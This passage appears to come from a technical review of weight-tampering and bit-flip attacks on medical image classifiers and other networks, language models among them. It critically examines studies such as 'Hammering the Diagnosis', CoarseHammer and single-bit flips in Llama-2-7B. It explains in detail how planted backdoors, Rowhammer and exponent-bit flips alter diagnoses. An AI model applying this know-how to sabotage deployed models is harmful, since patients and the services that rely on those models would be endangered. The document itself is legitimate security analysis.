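The 2018 attack looks far more durable than the one in the 2017 conference paper, where changes of 0.001 succeeded in only about half the trials after full fine-tuning. However, the 2018 changes may have been much larger in total, and larger changes would be expected to survive better. In 2017, 0.001 was the whole change to each weight, while in 2018 it was a multiplier that the attack applied again in every round.

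Ji and colleagues report no skin cancer result for a developer who freezes the feature extractor and trains only the head. In the speech system, training only the head raised the attack's success rate to 100%, but accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than with full fine-tuning, so they did not pursue it. Many medical developers do freeze the extractor, and the attack should work at least as well on their systems.

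### Other heads and several targets at once

The attack never uses the developer's head, so changing the head tests how general the attack is. The default head was a single layer of scores followed by softmax. With a second such layer, the attack succeeded in 99% of trials. Adding a residual layer lowered the rate to 94%, and adding a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights repeatedly across its input, lowered it to 80%. The accuracy gaps for these three heads were 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 points.

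Of the altered extractors, 73% fooled the classifier with all of the alternative heads. This matters to an attacker who must release one extractor without knowing which head a developer will attach to it. Ji and colleagues attribute the transfer to the simplicity of most heads.

To attack several images with one altered extractor, the attacker adds up φ⁺ over the targets, much as in the untested 2017 version. The attacker could also target the images one after another, but the altered weights and side effects would accumulate. A trial counted as a success only if the classifier misdiagnosed every target. With five targets, 97% of trials succeeded, and with ten, 90% did. Ten independent attacks, each with a 98% chance of success, would all succeed only about 82% of the time, so the targets do not seem to interfere with each other. The accuracy gap grew to 0.8 points for five targets and 1.2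 for ten, and the average confidence fell slightly, to 0.829 for ten.

### How many weights changed, and by how much

Ji and colleagues describe the attack as slightly modifying a minimal subset of the extractor's weights. For the skin cancer model, they do not report how many weights changed or by how much, and neither can be calculated from their settings. At θ = 0.95, no more than 5% of a layer's weights can change in one round, but they do not name the layer or give the number of rounds, and each round may select different weights. The closest figures are from their experiment on a self-driving system, where a column headed "ΔNeuron" contains 0.11% and 0.14%. They do not explain the heading. If it means the share of altered weights, these values fall within the range of the 2017 preprint's figures, though for a different network.

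The size of the changes is just as uncertain. One update is λ times φ⁺(w), and φ⁺(w) can be large or small. An appendix also describes a version in which λ adapts to each weight:

λ = λ₀ / √(Σ φ⁺(w)² + ε₀),

where λ₀ is the starting value, the sum runs over all the rounds so far, and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first update is then almost exactly λ₀, whatever the weight's influence. If φ⁺(w) stayed the same, the later updates would be λ₀/√2, λ₀/√3 and so on. With λ₀ at 0.001, a weight that qualified in 100 rounds would move by about 0.019 in total, nearly twenty times λ₀. Elsewhere the researchers write that a difference of 0.0001 is enough for the attack. They presumably mean λ, in which case the weights themselves may have moved considerably further.

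### An image is not a patient

Ji and colleagues also tested ten noisy copies of each target on which the attack had succeeded, and in every row of the table the altered classifier misdiagnosed all of them. At θ = 0.99, this 100% rate covers copies of 76 images and leaves out the 24 on which the attack failed. The result is weak evidence that the attack would carry over to a new photograph. The copies come from the same masking procedure that the attack uses to find the salient features, so the attack was in effect tailored to them. Each copy also keeps the lesion's original position, angle and lighting, and the noise barely changes the pixels that matter most.

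Photographs of the same lesion differ in angle, distance, focus and light, and these differences can change a classifier's diagnosis even when nobody has attacked it. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, using models that distinguished melanoma from nevus about as well as dermatologists did. Their test images from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco included 79 lesions with more than one photograph from the same visit. For 24 of these lesions (30%), the model classified one photograph as melanoma but not another. Simple edits such as rotating an image or changing its brightness reversed the result for 16 of 101 lesions. *From Slide to Insight*, a review of AI in melanoma diagnosis, cites a similar result by Maron and colleagues, whose classifiers changed their diagnosis between images of the same lesion 10% to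 30% of the time.

If ordinary differences between two photographs of a lesion can change the classifier's diagnosis, they may also prevent a weight change fitted to one photograph from working on the other. The attack should therefore succeed less often on new photographs, though it may still work on some. Some of the lesions in the study by Young and colleagues were probably close calls, whereas the 2018 attack gave its targets an average confidence of 0.865 in the wrong diagnosis. The differences in a new photograph would have to overcome that margin. The unaltered classifier might also miss the melanoma in the new photograph without any attack.

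The distinction matters in practice because the attacker must have the target image before altering the extractor, and the developer builds, fine-tunes and installs the classifier only afterwards. By then a clinic would normally take a new photograph of the patient. The attack as tested better fits a clinic that runs a newly installed classifier over stored images, or a person who submits a photograph that the attacker already has. In their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) judge that the attack applies only to a limited set of inputs, unlike one that responds to a trigger pattern on any image. They also judge that an attacker could achieve a comparable effect by manipulating the image instead.

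Ji and colleagues could have tested the stronger claim in their face recognition experiment by altering the model for one photograph of a person and trying it on that person's other photographs. Their data contained 25,000 photographs of 500 people, or about 50 each. But they report results only for the target photographs and noisy copies of them.

Later research on faces did make this test. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, attacked a network that compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The network turns each photograph into a list of features, v, which can be pictured as an arrow. Arrows for the same person point in nearly the same direction, and those for different people are almost at right angles. From several photographs of the chosen person, the attacker calculates an average direction c, with length 1, and changes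 the last layer so that every v becomes

v′ = v − (v · c) c.

This removes the part of each arrow that lies along c. The arrows for the chosen person's photographs lose what they had in common and keep only their differences, so the network no longer matches those photographs to each other. Other people's arrows change little because only a small part of them lies along c. Zehavi and colleagues measured success on a separate set of photographs. In 100 attacks on randomly chosen people, the altered network failed to match 97.4% of the pairs that showed the chosen person, while its accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 99.32%.

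Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered a face recognition network's weights so that it would accept the attacker's undisguised face as somebody else's. Zehavi and colleagues put the average success rate of that attack at only about 37%. Using several images of the target has also helped in data poisoning. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) aimed poisoned training examples at the average features of several images of one object, and the resulting error carried over to images of the object that the attacker had not used.

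It is doubtful that the success with faces would carry over to skin lesions. Training a face recognition network groups all the photographs of one person together and keeps different people apart, so each person has a direction of their own. Training a skin classifier groups lesions by diagnosis, without specifically separating one patient's melanoma from another's. An alteration broad enough to cover every photograph of one melanoma might therefore also affect other melanomas, which would widen the accuracy gap. This could be tested directly on a collection with repeated photographs of the same lesion, like the one Young and colleagues used, by altering the model for one photograph and measuring the success rate on the lesion's other photographs.

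## The 2025 experiment: flipping 20 bits in a skin lesion model

In *Hammering the Diagnosis*, Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025) flipped 20 of the binary digits that store a skin lesion classifier's weights. This changed only five weights, but some of the flips could multiply a weight by more than 10³⁸. The 2017 attack changed thousands of weights, each by a few thousandths. The 2025 attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.73% to 86.83% and made it give one fixed diagnosis to about 82.5% of images that carried a white square.

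In this attack, the attacker changes the weights in the memory of the machine that runs the finished classifier, whereas the earlier attacks altered the model file before the developer downloaded it. It also relies on a trigger pattern instead of a single target image. The 82.5% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers simulated the flips in software and left out a necessary control.

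### How a computer stores a weight

Neural network software usually stores a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Counting from 0 at the right-hand end, bits 0 to 22 hold a fraction m, bits 23 to 30 hold an exponent E, and bit 31 holds the sign s. The value of the weight is

w = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + m).

This is scientific notation in base 2. The exponent sets the rough size of the number and the fraction supplies its digits.

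A weight of 0.01 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so m is 0.28 and E is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Bit 30 is the leftmost digit of E, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises E by 128 to 248, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Latibari and colleagues flipped bit 30 and three bits of the fraction, which would change a weight of 0.01 as follows.

| Bit flipped | Part of the number | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | low end of the fraction | 0.01000012 |
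| 20 | high end of the fraction | 0.011 |
| 22 | top of the fraction | 0.014 |
| 30 | top of the exponent | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Terminal Brain Damage* that trained weights mostly fall between −1 and 1, and that every weight in that range has a 0 in bit 30. (They call it the 31st bit because they count from 1.) Flipping that bit therefore makes almost any weight enormous. Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers have no exponent, so a flip changes them far less.

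### Rowhammer in principle

Rowhammer lets a program change bits that it has no permission to write. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses the same rows often enough, some cells in a neighbouring row lose their charge before the next refresh, and their bits flip. That row may hold the weights of somebody else's classifier. The attacker's program must run on the same physical machine as the classifier, for example on a shared cloud server.

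The attacker can flip only bits stored in vulnerable memory cells. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ROBBIN* that only about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and that their locations differ even between chips of the same type. Operating systems allocate memory in pages of 32,768 bits, so a typical page would have about 16 vulnerable cells. The attack also flips vulnerable bits that the attacker did not target, and one of these flips may ruin the model. The attacker must therefore find a page where the vulnerable cells match the bits to be flipped, then get the operating system to place the weights there.

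Twenty chosen bits are far too many to flip this way. If the vulnerable cells are scattered at random, the chance that four given bits of one weight all fall on vulnerable cells of a page is 0.0005⁴, or about one in 16 trillion. A 16-gigabyte memory has only about four million pages, so it would contain about one page on which two given bits could both flip. Roy and colleagues rate two earlier attacks, which needed 12 and 84 chosen flips in non-medical models, as impossible to carry out in real memory. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, flipped bits in real memory modules, but they designed their attack to need only one flip.

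Latibari and colleagues describe no physical Rowhammer attack. They ran all their experiments in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, on NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, and they write that their choice of bits allowed them to "simulate" the attack. They name no memory module and report no search for vulnerable cells. Because software can change any bit of a weight directly, the experiments show what these flips would do to a classifier if an attacker could make them, but not whether Rowhammer could make them. Latibari and colleagues nevertheless present their paper as the first demonstration of a Rowhammer-induced attack in medical imaging.

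### The classifier, the flips and the white square

The main experiment used MobileViT, a compact image network with 5.6 million weights. It combines convolutional layers with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained copy for 10 epochs on skin lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which also supplied the images for the 2017 and 2018 experiments. They do not say which of the collaboration's datasets they used, how many diagnoses it covers or how common each diagnosis is.

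They then flipped bits 7, 20, 22 and 30 in each of five weights in the classifier head, which receives 640 features. These weights, numbered 300, 777, 900, 1100 and 1234, are less than one in a million of the total. The researchers chose them for their "relative position and potential influence" and describe no calculation that ties them to a particular diagnosis or trigger pattern.

The trigger was a small white square in one corner of each test image. An attacker would therefore have to tamper with the images as well as the memory, even though the paper's introduction says the attack leaves the scan unaltered. The attack counted as successful if the classifier gave a marked image diagnosis 0, which the paper does not name.

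The paper is also inconsistent about what the attacker must know. In its threat model, the attacker corrupts the weights without direct access to the model's architecture, but in its description of the attack, the attacker studies that architecture to decide which weights to change. An attacker must know the weights' values and their locations in memory to flip chosen bits with a predictable effect, but does not need the training data.

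### Results for four networks

The researchers repeated the test with three other networks fine-tuned on the same task. ResNet18 is a convolutional network, while DeiT-S and Swin-Tiny use attention. The last column's heading is taken from the paper.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after flips | "Bit-flip + Trigger Acc" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 5.6 | 91.73% | 86.83% | 82.51% |
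| ResNet18 | 11.7 | 91.67% | 63.55% | 65.97% |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 91.28% | 10.31% | 4.2% |
| Swin-Tiny | 28.3 | 91.35% | 90.97% | 92.56% |

With the same number of flips, Swin-Tiny lost less than half a percentage point and DeiT-S lost 81 points. Latibari and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the size of the head. DeiT-S has 384 features, ResNet18 has 512, MobileViT has 640 and Swin-Tiny has 768, so the same number of flips damages a larger share of the weights in a small head. But Swin-Tiny has only twice as many features as DeiT-S, and a single enormous weight can ruin a head of any size.

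Chance may explain more of the difference. The researchers flipped bits in randomly selected weights for these comparisons and reported a single result per network, not an average over repeated selections. Another selection might have done little harm to DeiT-S and severe harm to Swin-Tiny. Their test of different numbers of flips in MobileViT's head suggests that the result can depend heavily on which bits change.

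| Bits flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.73% |
| 5 | 89.44% |
| 10 | 27.48% |
| 20 | 85.31% |
| 50 | 51.65% |
| 100 | 51.65% |

Ten flips did far more damage than 20. The accuracy for 20 flips also differs from the 86.83% in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain why.

### Is 86.83% accuracy plausible?

The flips of bit 30 make the high accuracy surprising. If a weight in the head becomes 3.4 × 10³⁶ and its feature is 0.5, their product adds 1.7 × 10³⁶ to the score for one diagnosis, while an unaffected diagnosis has an ordinary score such as 2 or −3. The classifier then gives the affected diagnosis to every image in which that feature is positive. If the weight was originally negative, the score becomes very negative instead, and the classifier never gives the diagnosis to those images. Li and colleagues decided against flipping the top exponent bit for this reason. In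 their tests on a network that classified everyday objects, setting a final-layer weight to just 40 could reduce accuracy significantly.

Accuracy can stay high after such a change if, for example, the feature is exactly zero in most images or the affected diagnosis is so rare in the test set that getting it wrong barely matters. The positions of the altered weights make these explanations less likely. If the researchers numbered the weights in PyTorch's usual order, the first 640 belong to diagnosis 0 and the next 640 to diagnosis 1. Weight 300 would then affect diagnosis 0, the one the attacker wants, and the other four weights would affect diagnosis 1.

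Leaving diagnosis 1 aside, if weight 300 became enormous and positive, the classifier would give diagnosis 0 whenever feature 300 was positive. For the classifier to remain right on 86.83% of ordinary images, that feature would have to be positive in most lesions of type 0 and zero or negative in most others. For 82.5% of marked images to receive diagnosis 0, the white square would have to make the feature positive in most of them. Both conditions could be true, but the researchers did not select the weight for this behaviour. They also do not report the altered weights' values or the results for each diagnosis, which could show whether the conditions hold. The figure is therefore surprising, but nothing in the paper proves it wrong.

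Their explanation of the recovery at 20 flips is harder to accept. They attribute the collapse at 10 flips to the top exponent bits of weights such as 777, 900 and 1100, and suggest that the additional flips at 20 hit less sensitive bits and diluted the effect. Flips in the fraction cannot dilute it, because they change a weight by less than a factor of two, so a weight of 10³⁶ stays enormous. An enormous weight for a competing diagnosis could change the outcome, and so could flipping the same bit a second time, which would restore the original weight. The 20 flips may also have been a fresh selection that left out the most harmful bits.

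The models with 50 and 100 flipped bits both had an accuracy of 51.65%, probably because each gave every image the same diagnosis, which was correct for that share of the test set. Latibari and colleagues describe the output of these models as close to random, but two models guessing at random would be unlikely to match to two decimal places.

### What the 82.5% success rate leaves open

The success rate is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often the unaltered classifier gives diagnosis 0 to images with the white square, or how often the altered classifier gives it to images without the square. If either rate were also around 80%, combining the flips with the square would have added almost nothing.

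Some successes probably required no attack. The researchers relabelled every marked image as diagnosis 0, apparently including those that really were of that type. If half of the test images belonged to diagnosis 0, a normal classifier unaffected by the square would be counted as successful on about half of them. This is unlikely to account for the whole 82.5%. If one diagnosis does make up 51.65% of the test set, no other can exceed 48.35%, so recognising the true cases of diagnosis 0 would give a success rate of at most about 52%.

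The white square itself could account for the rest. A classifier that has rarely or never seen a white square in the corner of a skin image may react to it unpredictably, for example by favouring diagnosis 0. The results for other parts of MobileViT support this explanation. When the researchers flipped 20 bits in one of two attention layers instead of the head, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in one case and rose slightly in the other, yet the reported success rates were 96.06% and 93.13%. Flips in a layer of another kind also lowered accuracy by less than half a point, with a reported success rate of up to 100%.

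Latibari and colleagues conclude that a layer can carry a hidden response without any visible loss of accuracy. That is possible in principle, but there is no reason to expect their method to create such a response, because they chose the flips and the square independently. Li and colleagues warn that a preset trigger pattern may fail to activate an altered weight, so they choose the weight first and then compute a pattern that activates it. When flips that barely affect ordinary diagnoses seem to produce a near-perfect response to an unrelated mark, the classifier may well have responded to the mark before the flips. Running the unaltered model on the marked images would show whether it did.

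### High and low figures both count as success

The researchers also attacked classifiers for four other kinds of medical image, presumably with MobileViT again. Three of the datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized medical images.| Dataset | Kind of image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after flips | "Bit-flip + Trigger Acc" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | MRI scans of the brain | 98.93% | 76.22% | 25.15% |
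| ChestMNIST | chest X-rays | 94.31% | 94.24% | 13.89% |
| BreastMNIST | breast ultrasound images | 85.9% | 85.9% | 17.31% |
| OrganSMNIST | slices of abdominal CT scans | 81.41% | 80.77% | 9.62% |

With no white square added, the flips left performance nearly unchanged on three of the four datasets, but the brain tumour classifier lost almost 23 percentage points. Latibari and colleagues, however, write that performance was nearly unchanged on all four.

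The last column has the same heading as in the skin lesion results, but the researchers interpret it in the opposite way. For skin lesions, they treat the high figures as attack success rates, which the abstract gives as 82.51% for MobileViT and 92.56% for Swin-Tiny. For the four other datasets, they treat the low figures as accuracy and present the sharp drops as proof that the attack works.

Neither interpretation makes the attack successful in both sets of results. If the column always contains success rates, the attack did well on two of the skin lesion networks but reached only 10% to 25% on the other datasets. If it always contains accuracy, the attack did well on the other datasets, but on skin lesions the white square lowered MobileViT's accuracy by only about four more points and did not lower Swin-Tiny's. The researchers may have measured different things in the two experiments,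 in which case the shared heading is merely misleading, but they do not say so.

Some of the low figures are ambiguous even by themselves. The figure reported for OrganSMNIST, which has 11 classes, is 9.62%. Suppose the classes were equally common. If the classifier assigned every marked image to class 0, its accuracy would be one in 11, or 9.1%. If the square had no effect, a good classifier would assign about one image in 11 to class 0, so the attack's success rate would also be about 9.1%. The 9.62% could therefore indicate near-complete success if it measures accuracy, or near-complete failure if it measures success rate.

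BreastMNIST poses a different problem because it has only two classes, the larger of which probably makes up about 73% of the images. *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?* (Latibari, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, reports that another classifier's accuracy on this dataset settled at 73.10% under heavy image noise, as it would if the classifier always chose the larger class. A classifier forced to give every marked image the same answer should therefore be right about 73% or 27% of the time. An accuracy of 17.31% is lower than either, so the square would have to have reversed most diagnoses in both directions. That would be serious damage, but it differs from the original paper's description of an attack that forces a single chosen diagnosis.

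### The 2026 follow-up

The follow-up study tests another network, MedMamba, on ten MedMNIST datasets. This time, Latibari and colleagues state that they emulated the flips in software. They also averaged the results of random flips over several trials, which gives a better estimate of typical damage than one selection per network.

On DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images, the unaltered network classified 79.35% of images correctly. Random flips across the whole network reduced average accuracy to 78.64% for one flip, 75.15% for two, 77.96% for four, 48.10% for eight and 34.42% for 16. Four flips did less harm than two even after averaging, so the choice of bits is enough to explain the partial recovery in the 2025 series. When the researchers restricted the flips to the classifier head, one flip lowered the average to 73.37% and 16 lowered it to 42.76%. The MobileViT in the main 2025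 experiment kept 86.83% accuracy with 20 flips in its head, five of them in the top exponent bit. That result looks fortunate by comparison, though the comparison is only rough because the networks and the choice of bits differ.

The two studies also differ on which layers are most vulnerable. In MobileViT, flipping bits in the head reduced accuracy more than flipping bits in the attention layers. In MedMamba, the early layers were generally more vulnerable. Eight flips in the layer that first processes the image reduced accuracy on DermaMNIST to 7.10%, compared with 43.27% for eight flips in the head.

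The researchers then looked for the most damage that very few flips could do. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, they tried many random flips and kept the most harmful. Flipping one exponent bit reduced accuracy from 97.63% to 9.09%. This supports the claim that a tiny number of flips can disable a medical classifier, but users would probably notice such a severe failure quickly.

The follow-up uses no trigger pattern, so it does not test whether bit flips can plant a hidden response to a white square. No independent replication of the 2025 attack appears to have been published by October 2026.

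## Smaller edits in other models: single images, single bits and medical text

Outside medical imaging, researchers have changed a classifier's answer for one chosen picture with about seven bit flips, or about one if the attacker had prepared the model beforehand. Other attacks have ruined entire networks with about a dozen flips, or replaced single medical facts in a language model. The image classifiers sorted pictures of everyday things, and the language models completed medical sentences and answered exam questions, so none of these experiments measured clinical misdiagnosis.

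### One chosen image and about seven flips

*Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack most similar to those on skin lesion classifiers. It makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer for one specific image. As in the 2025 skin lesion experiment, the attacker changes a finished classifier in the memory of the running machine, but this attacker calculates which bits to flip and adds no trigger pattern to the image. The weights are 8-bit or 4-bit whole numbers, so flipping a bit cannot make a weight enormous.

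The attack changes only the classifier head, and within it only the weights of two classes, the correct class s and the class t that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for new bits b̂ that minimise

L₁(b̂) + λ · L₂(b̂),

with at most k bits different from the original. L₁ measures how far the target image still is from the wrong answer:

L₁ = max(m − z_t + δ, 0) + max(z_s − m + δ, 0).

The altered weights give the attacker's class a score of z_t and the correct class a score of z_s, m is the highest score that the original classifier gave any class other than s, and δ is a safety margin. Suppose that m is 6, δ is 1, and the image starts with a score of 9 for its correct class and 2 for the attacker's class. L₁ starts at 5 + 4 = 9 and reaches zero once z_t is at least 7 and z_s is at most 5. L₂ is the classifier's error on a small set of other images, and λ determines how much priority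 the attacker gives to limiting that error.

An 8-bit ResNet-18 has 512 weights per class, so the two classes have 8,192 bits in total. There are about 5 × 10²³ ways to choose seven of those bits, which is too many to try. Bai and colleagues instead let each bit take any value between 0 and 1 during the search so they can use gradients. They also require the list of bits to lie on a sphere through the corners of the region of allowed values. With two bits, that region is a square, and the circle through its corners meets it only at those corners. The search therefore has to end at a corner, where every bit is exactly 0 or 1.

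They attacked 1,000 images from each of two standard collections, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Average bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 8-bit | 92.16% | 88.20% | 100% | 5.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 4-bit | 91.90% | 87.82% | 100% | 5.25 |
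| CIFAR-10 | VGG, 4-bit | 92.61% | 85.91% | 100% | 6.26 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 8-bit | 69.50% | 69.41% | 100% | 7.37 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 4-bit | 66.77% | 66.69% | 100% | 7.96 |
| ImageNet | VGG, 8-bit | 73.31% | 73.28% | 100% | 69.89 |
| ImageNet | VGG, 4-bit | 71.76% | 71.73% | 100% | 69.72 |

Attacking VGG on ImageNet took almost ten times as many bit flips as attacking ResNet, which Bai and colleagues attribute partly to VGG being a much wider network. A wide network adds up more features for each score, so a single weight usually matters less.

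The accuracy gap was 4 to 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but below 0.1 on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet has far more classes. The two altered classes make up a fifth of CIFAR-10 but only one five-hundredth of ImageNet, or 100 of its 50,000 validation images. The classifier could have misclassified about 45 more of those 100 images and lost only 0.09 points of overall accuracy.

CIFAR-10 is more relevant to medicine, because most of the skin classifiers described so far choose among only a few diagnoses. In a head that separates melanoma from nevus, this attack could alter every weight. A clinic might well notice a loss of four to seven points. The 2018 attack on the feature extractor had an accuracy gap of only 0.3 points with three diagnoses, so an attack that changes very few weights is not necessarily harder to notice.

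Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target image and a few hundred other images (128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet), knows every weight and its location in memory, and can flip any bit. The last assumption is doubtful because few memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer.

### Thirteen flips that destroy a model

Two years earlier, in *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 and reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The attack was untargeted, meaning it did not aim for a particular wrong answer.

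In each layer of the network, their search finds the bit whose change would raise the network's error fastest, flips it, records the error and restores the bit. After trying every layer, it keeps the most harmful flip and starts again. The attacker needs the weights and a sample of images, 256 for ImageNet. The correct labels aren't needed, because the search compares the damaged network's outputs with its original ones. On four smaller 8-bit networks trained on CIFAR-10, between 6 and 31 flips brought accuracy below 11%. The choice of bits matters far more than their number, since 100 random flips lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

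The flip counts for destroying a model and changing one answer are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. Rakin and colleagues could flip any bit in any layer, and every error helped, while Bai and colleagues had to produce one particular error without changing thousands of other answers. Bai and colleagues' attack still needed fewer flips on the 8-bit ResNet-18, about seven instead of 13, presumably because moving one image across a decision boundary requires a smaller change than disrupting the results for all images.

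The harm to a clinic would also differ, because it would mainly lose the service if its classifier were ruined, but might keep using one that failed for a single patient.

Some attacks target a whole class. T-BFA, described by Bai and colleagues, makes a network assign every image of one class, or of all classes, to a class the attacker chooses. A medical version might label every melanoma benign, but any test set containing melanomas would reveal this. When Bai and colleagues used T-BFA against single images on the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet, it needed about 25 bit flips and succeeded in only 79.3% of attempts.

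Rakin and colleagues also found that flipping the top exponent bit of one random floating-point weight could make a ResNet-18 useless. This is another reason to doubt the high accuracy reported in the 2025 skin lesion experiment.

### One flip, with the rest done in advance

Flipping seven chosen bits in real memory is hard because, as Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) note in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, leading Rowhammer tools could flip only one bit in each 4-kilobyte page. The weights of one class in an 8-bit ResNet-18 take up 512 bytes, so the two classes that Bai and colleagues alter would usually lie on one or two pages. Dong and colleagues reduced the number of flips to about one, but the attacker must also train the model that the victim installs.

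The attacker starts with an ordinary model and prepares two versions of it. The released version classifies the target image correctly, and the victim installs it. The flipped version misclassifies the target and exists only as a plan. The attacker trains the two together by minimising

L_b + λ₁(L_m + L_i) + λ₂‖b − b̂‖²,

where b and b̂ are the bits of the released and flipped versions. L_b is the error of both versions on ordinary images. L_m is large unless the flipped version gives the target the wrong class, and L_i is large unless the released version gives it the right one. Because every bit is 0 or 1, the last term is simply the number of bits in which the two versions differ.

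Dong and colleagues tested two networks on each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, with 1,000 target images per test. The method produced a working pair for at least 99.5% of the targets, and the two versions in a pair differed by 1.02 to 1.18 bits on average. The flipped version's accuracy was three to five percentage points below the original model's on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point below it on ImageNet.

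The single flip is only the last step of a larger edit. For an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the flipped version differed from the original model by 48 bits on average. The attacker had therefore made nearly all the changes before releasing the model, when there was no need for Rowhammer. (On this network, the method of Bai and colleagues needed 73 flips and succeeded in 97.2% of attempts. Their figure of about six for CIFAR-10 evidently depends on the network.)

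Because the attacker leaves one bit to flip later, the victim can test the released model, even on the target image, and find nothing wrong. But the preparation leaves the target close to the boundary between two classes. When Dong and colleagues tried other attack methods on released CIFAR-10 models, those methods also needed far fewer flips than on the original models, and two needed only about one.

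Fine-tuning often stops the prepared bit flip from working. After Dong and colleagues trained the released CIFAR-10 models further on 128 ordinary images, the flip worked in only 21% to 51% of cases, depending on the network. In the cases that failed, an attacker who knew the fine-tuned weights could calculate new flips. With the method of Bai and colleagues, this took three or four flips on average.

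A developer who adapts a pretrained network normally replaces the head, which would discard all the prepared weights. The danger is greater for a clinic that installs a complete classifier from an outside supplier, or for a company where the employee who trains the model is the attacker. Dong and colleagues describe the second case.

The attack also works less well with several target images. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, after its bits were flipped, was 89.03% accurate with one target, 85.35% with two and 75.59% with four, and four targets took about six flips. The 2018 attack handled ten skin images with an accuracy gap of 1.2 points. It could spread its changes over the much larger feature extractor, whereas this attack can change only the weights of the head for all its targets. Dong and colleagues suggest that the changes needed for different targets conflict, especially when the targets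 involve the same classes.

### Attacks that do not need the weights

These papers assumed that the attacker could read every weight and flip exactly the right bits. Later attacks have relaxed the first assumption, and some have also relaxed the second. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In one, the attacker uses a public model with the same design as the victim's to choose which bits to flip. Others damage program code instead of weights. The paper's own attack, CoarseHammer, works without access to weights, gradients or test images, and without hitting an exact bit.

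It exploits the few numbers that a network with 8-bit weights typically stores at higher precision, such as the offsets that its layers add to their sums. If an offset is a 32-bit integer with step size s, flipping bit k changes it by s · 2ᵏ. Flipping one of the highest bits therefore causes a very large change, which affects the same channel of the layer for every image. In six image and audio networks, the expected squared change in the scores from a random bit flip was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a typical group of offsets than for a typical group of 8-bit weights.

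At least 90% of the bits in these networks belong to 8-bit numbers, so flipping a random bit usually does little. This fits Rakin and colleagues' finding that 100 random flips hardly mattered. CoarseHammer targets the few high-precision numbers and can use a flip in any of their bits.

That makes the attack much easier to carry out in real memory. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements on 40 memory modules, in which 0.11 to 2,065 bits per million could flip, with a median of 33. At the median, a page would contain about one vulnerable cell, whereas the figure from Roy and colleagues implies 16. In simulated memory with only 0.01 vulnerable bits per million, an attacker who had searched one gigabyte would have about a 0.3% chance of being able to flip one specific bit, but at least a 95% chance for some bit among the high-precision numbers.

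In simulations where every attempted flip worked, CoarseHammer reduced each of ten models to chance accuracy (the accuracy of always giving the most common answer) in at least 81.5% of runs. Successful runs took a median of 24 flips or fewer. Abumandour and colleagues then attacked nine of the models on a real computer. The median accuracy of four language models on a multiple-choice exam fell from 56–63% to 25%, and a ResNet50's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. Continued fine-tuning gave only partial protection. When the simulated attacker flipped up to four bits before each of 50 rounds of training, all runs on four of the six smaller networks still ended at chance accuracy, as did 92% of runs on ResNet18 and 44% on ResNet50.

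The attacker still has to know the network's architecture and run a program on the same machine as the network. The vulnerable weights must also be in ordinary main memory, since Rowhammer does not affect the memory built into some specialised chips.

CoarseHammer does not need access to the weights because any damage to the classifier serves its purpose. An attacker who wanted one particular melanoma classified as benign would need to know how each bit flip changes that image's scores, which depends on the weights. CoarseHammer therefore makes it easier to disable a clinic's classifier, but it does not show how to make the classifier misdiagnose a chosen patient.

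A public pretrained model can also give an attacker partial knowledge of the weights in models built from it. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) chose bits in public language models and flipped the same bits, one at a time, in image-and-text models that others had built from them. For Llama-2-7B, the most harmful selection method produced 64 bits. Flipping any one of them cut accuracy by at least half in all three models built on Llama-2-7B, even though those models' weights may have since diverged from the original. The same method found no bit in Gemma-2-2B that reduced its accuracy by even a tenth, so results for one model may not hold for another. These attacks were untargeted too, and Wang and colleagues only simulated the flips.

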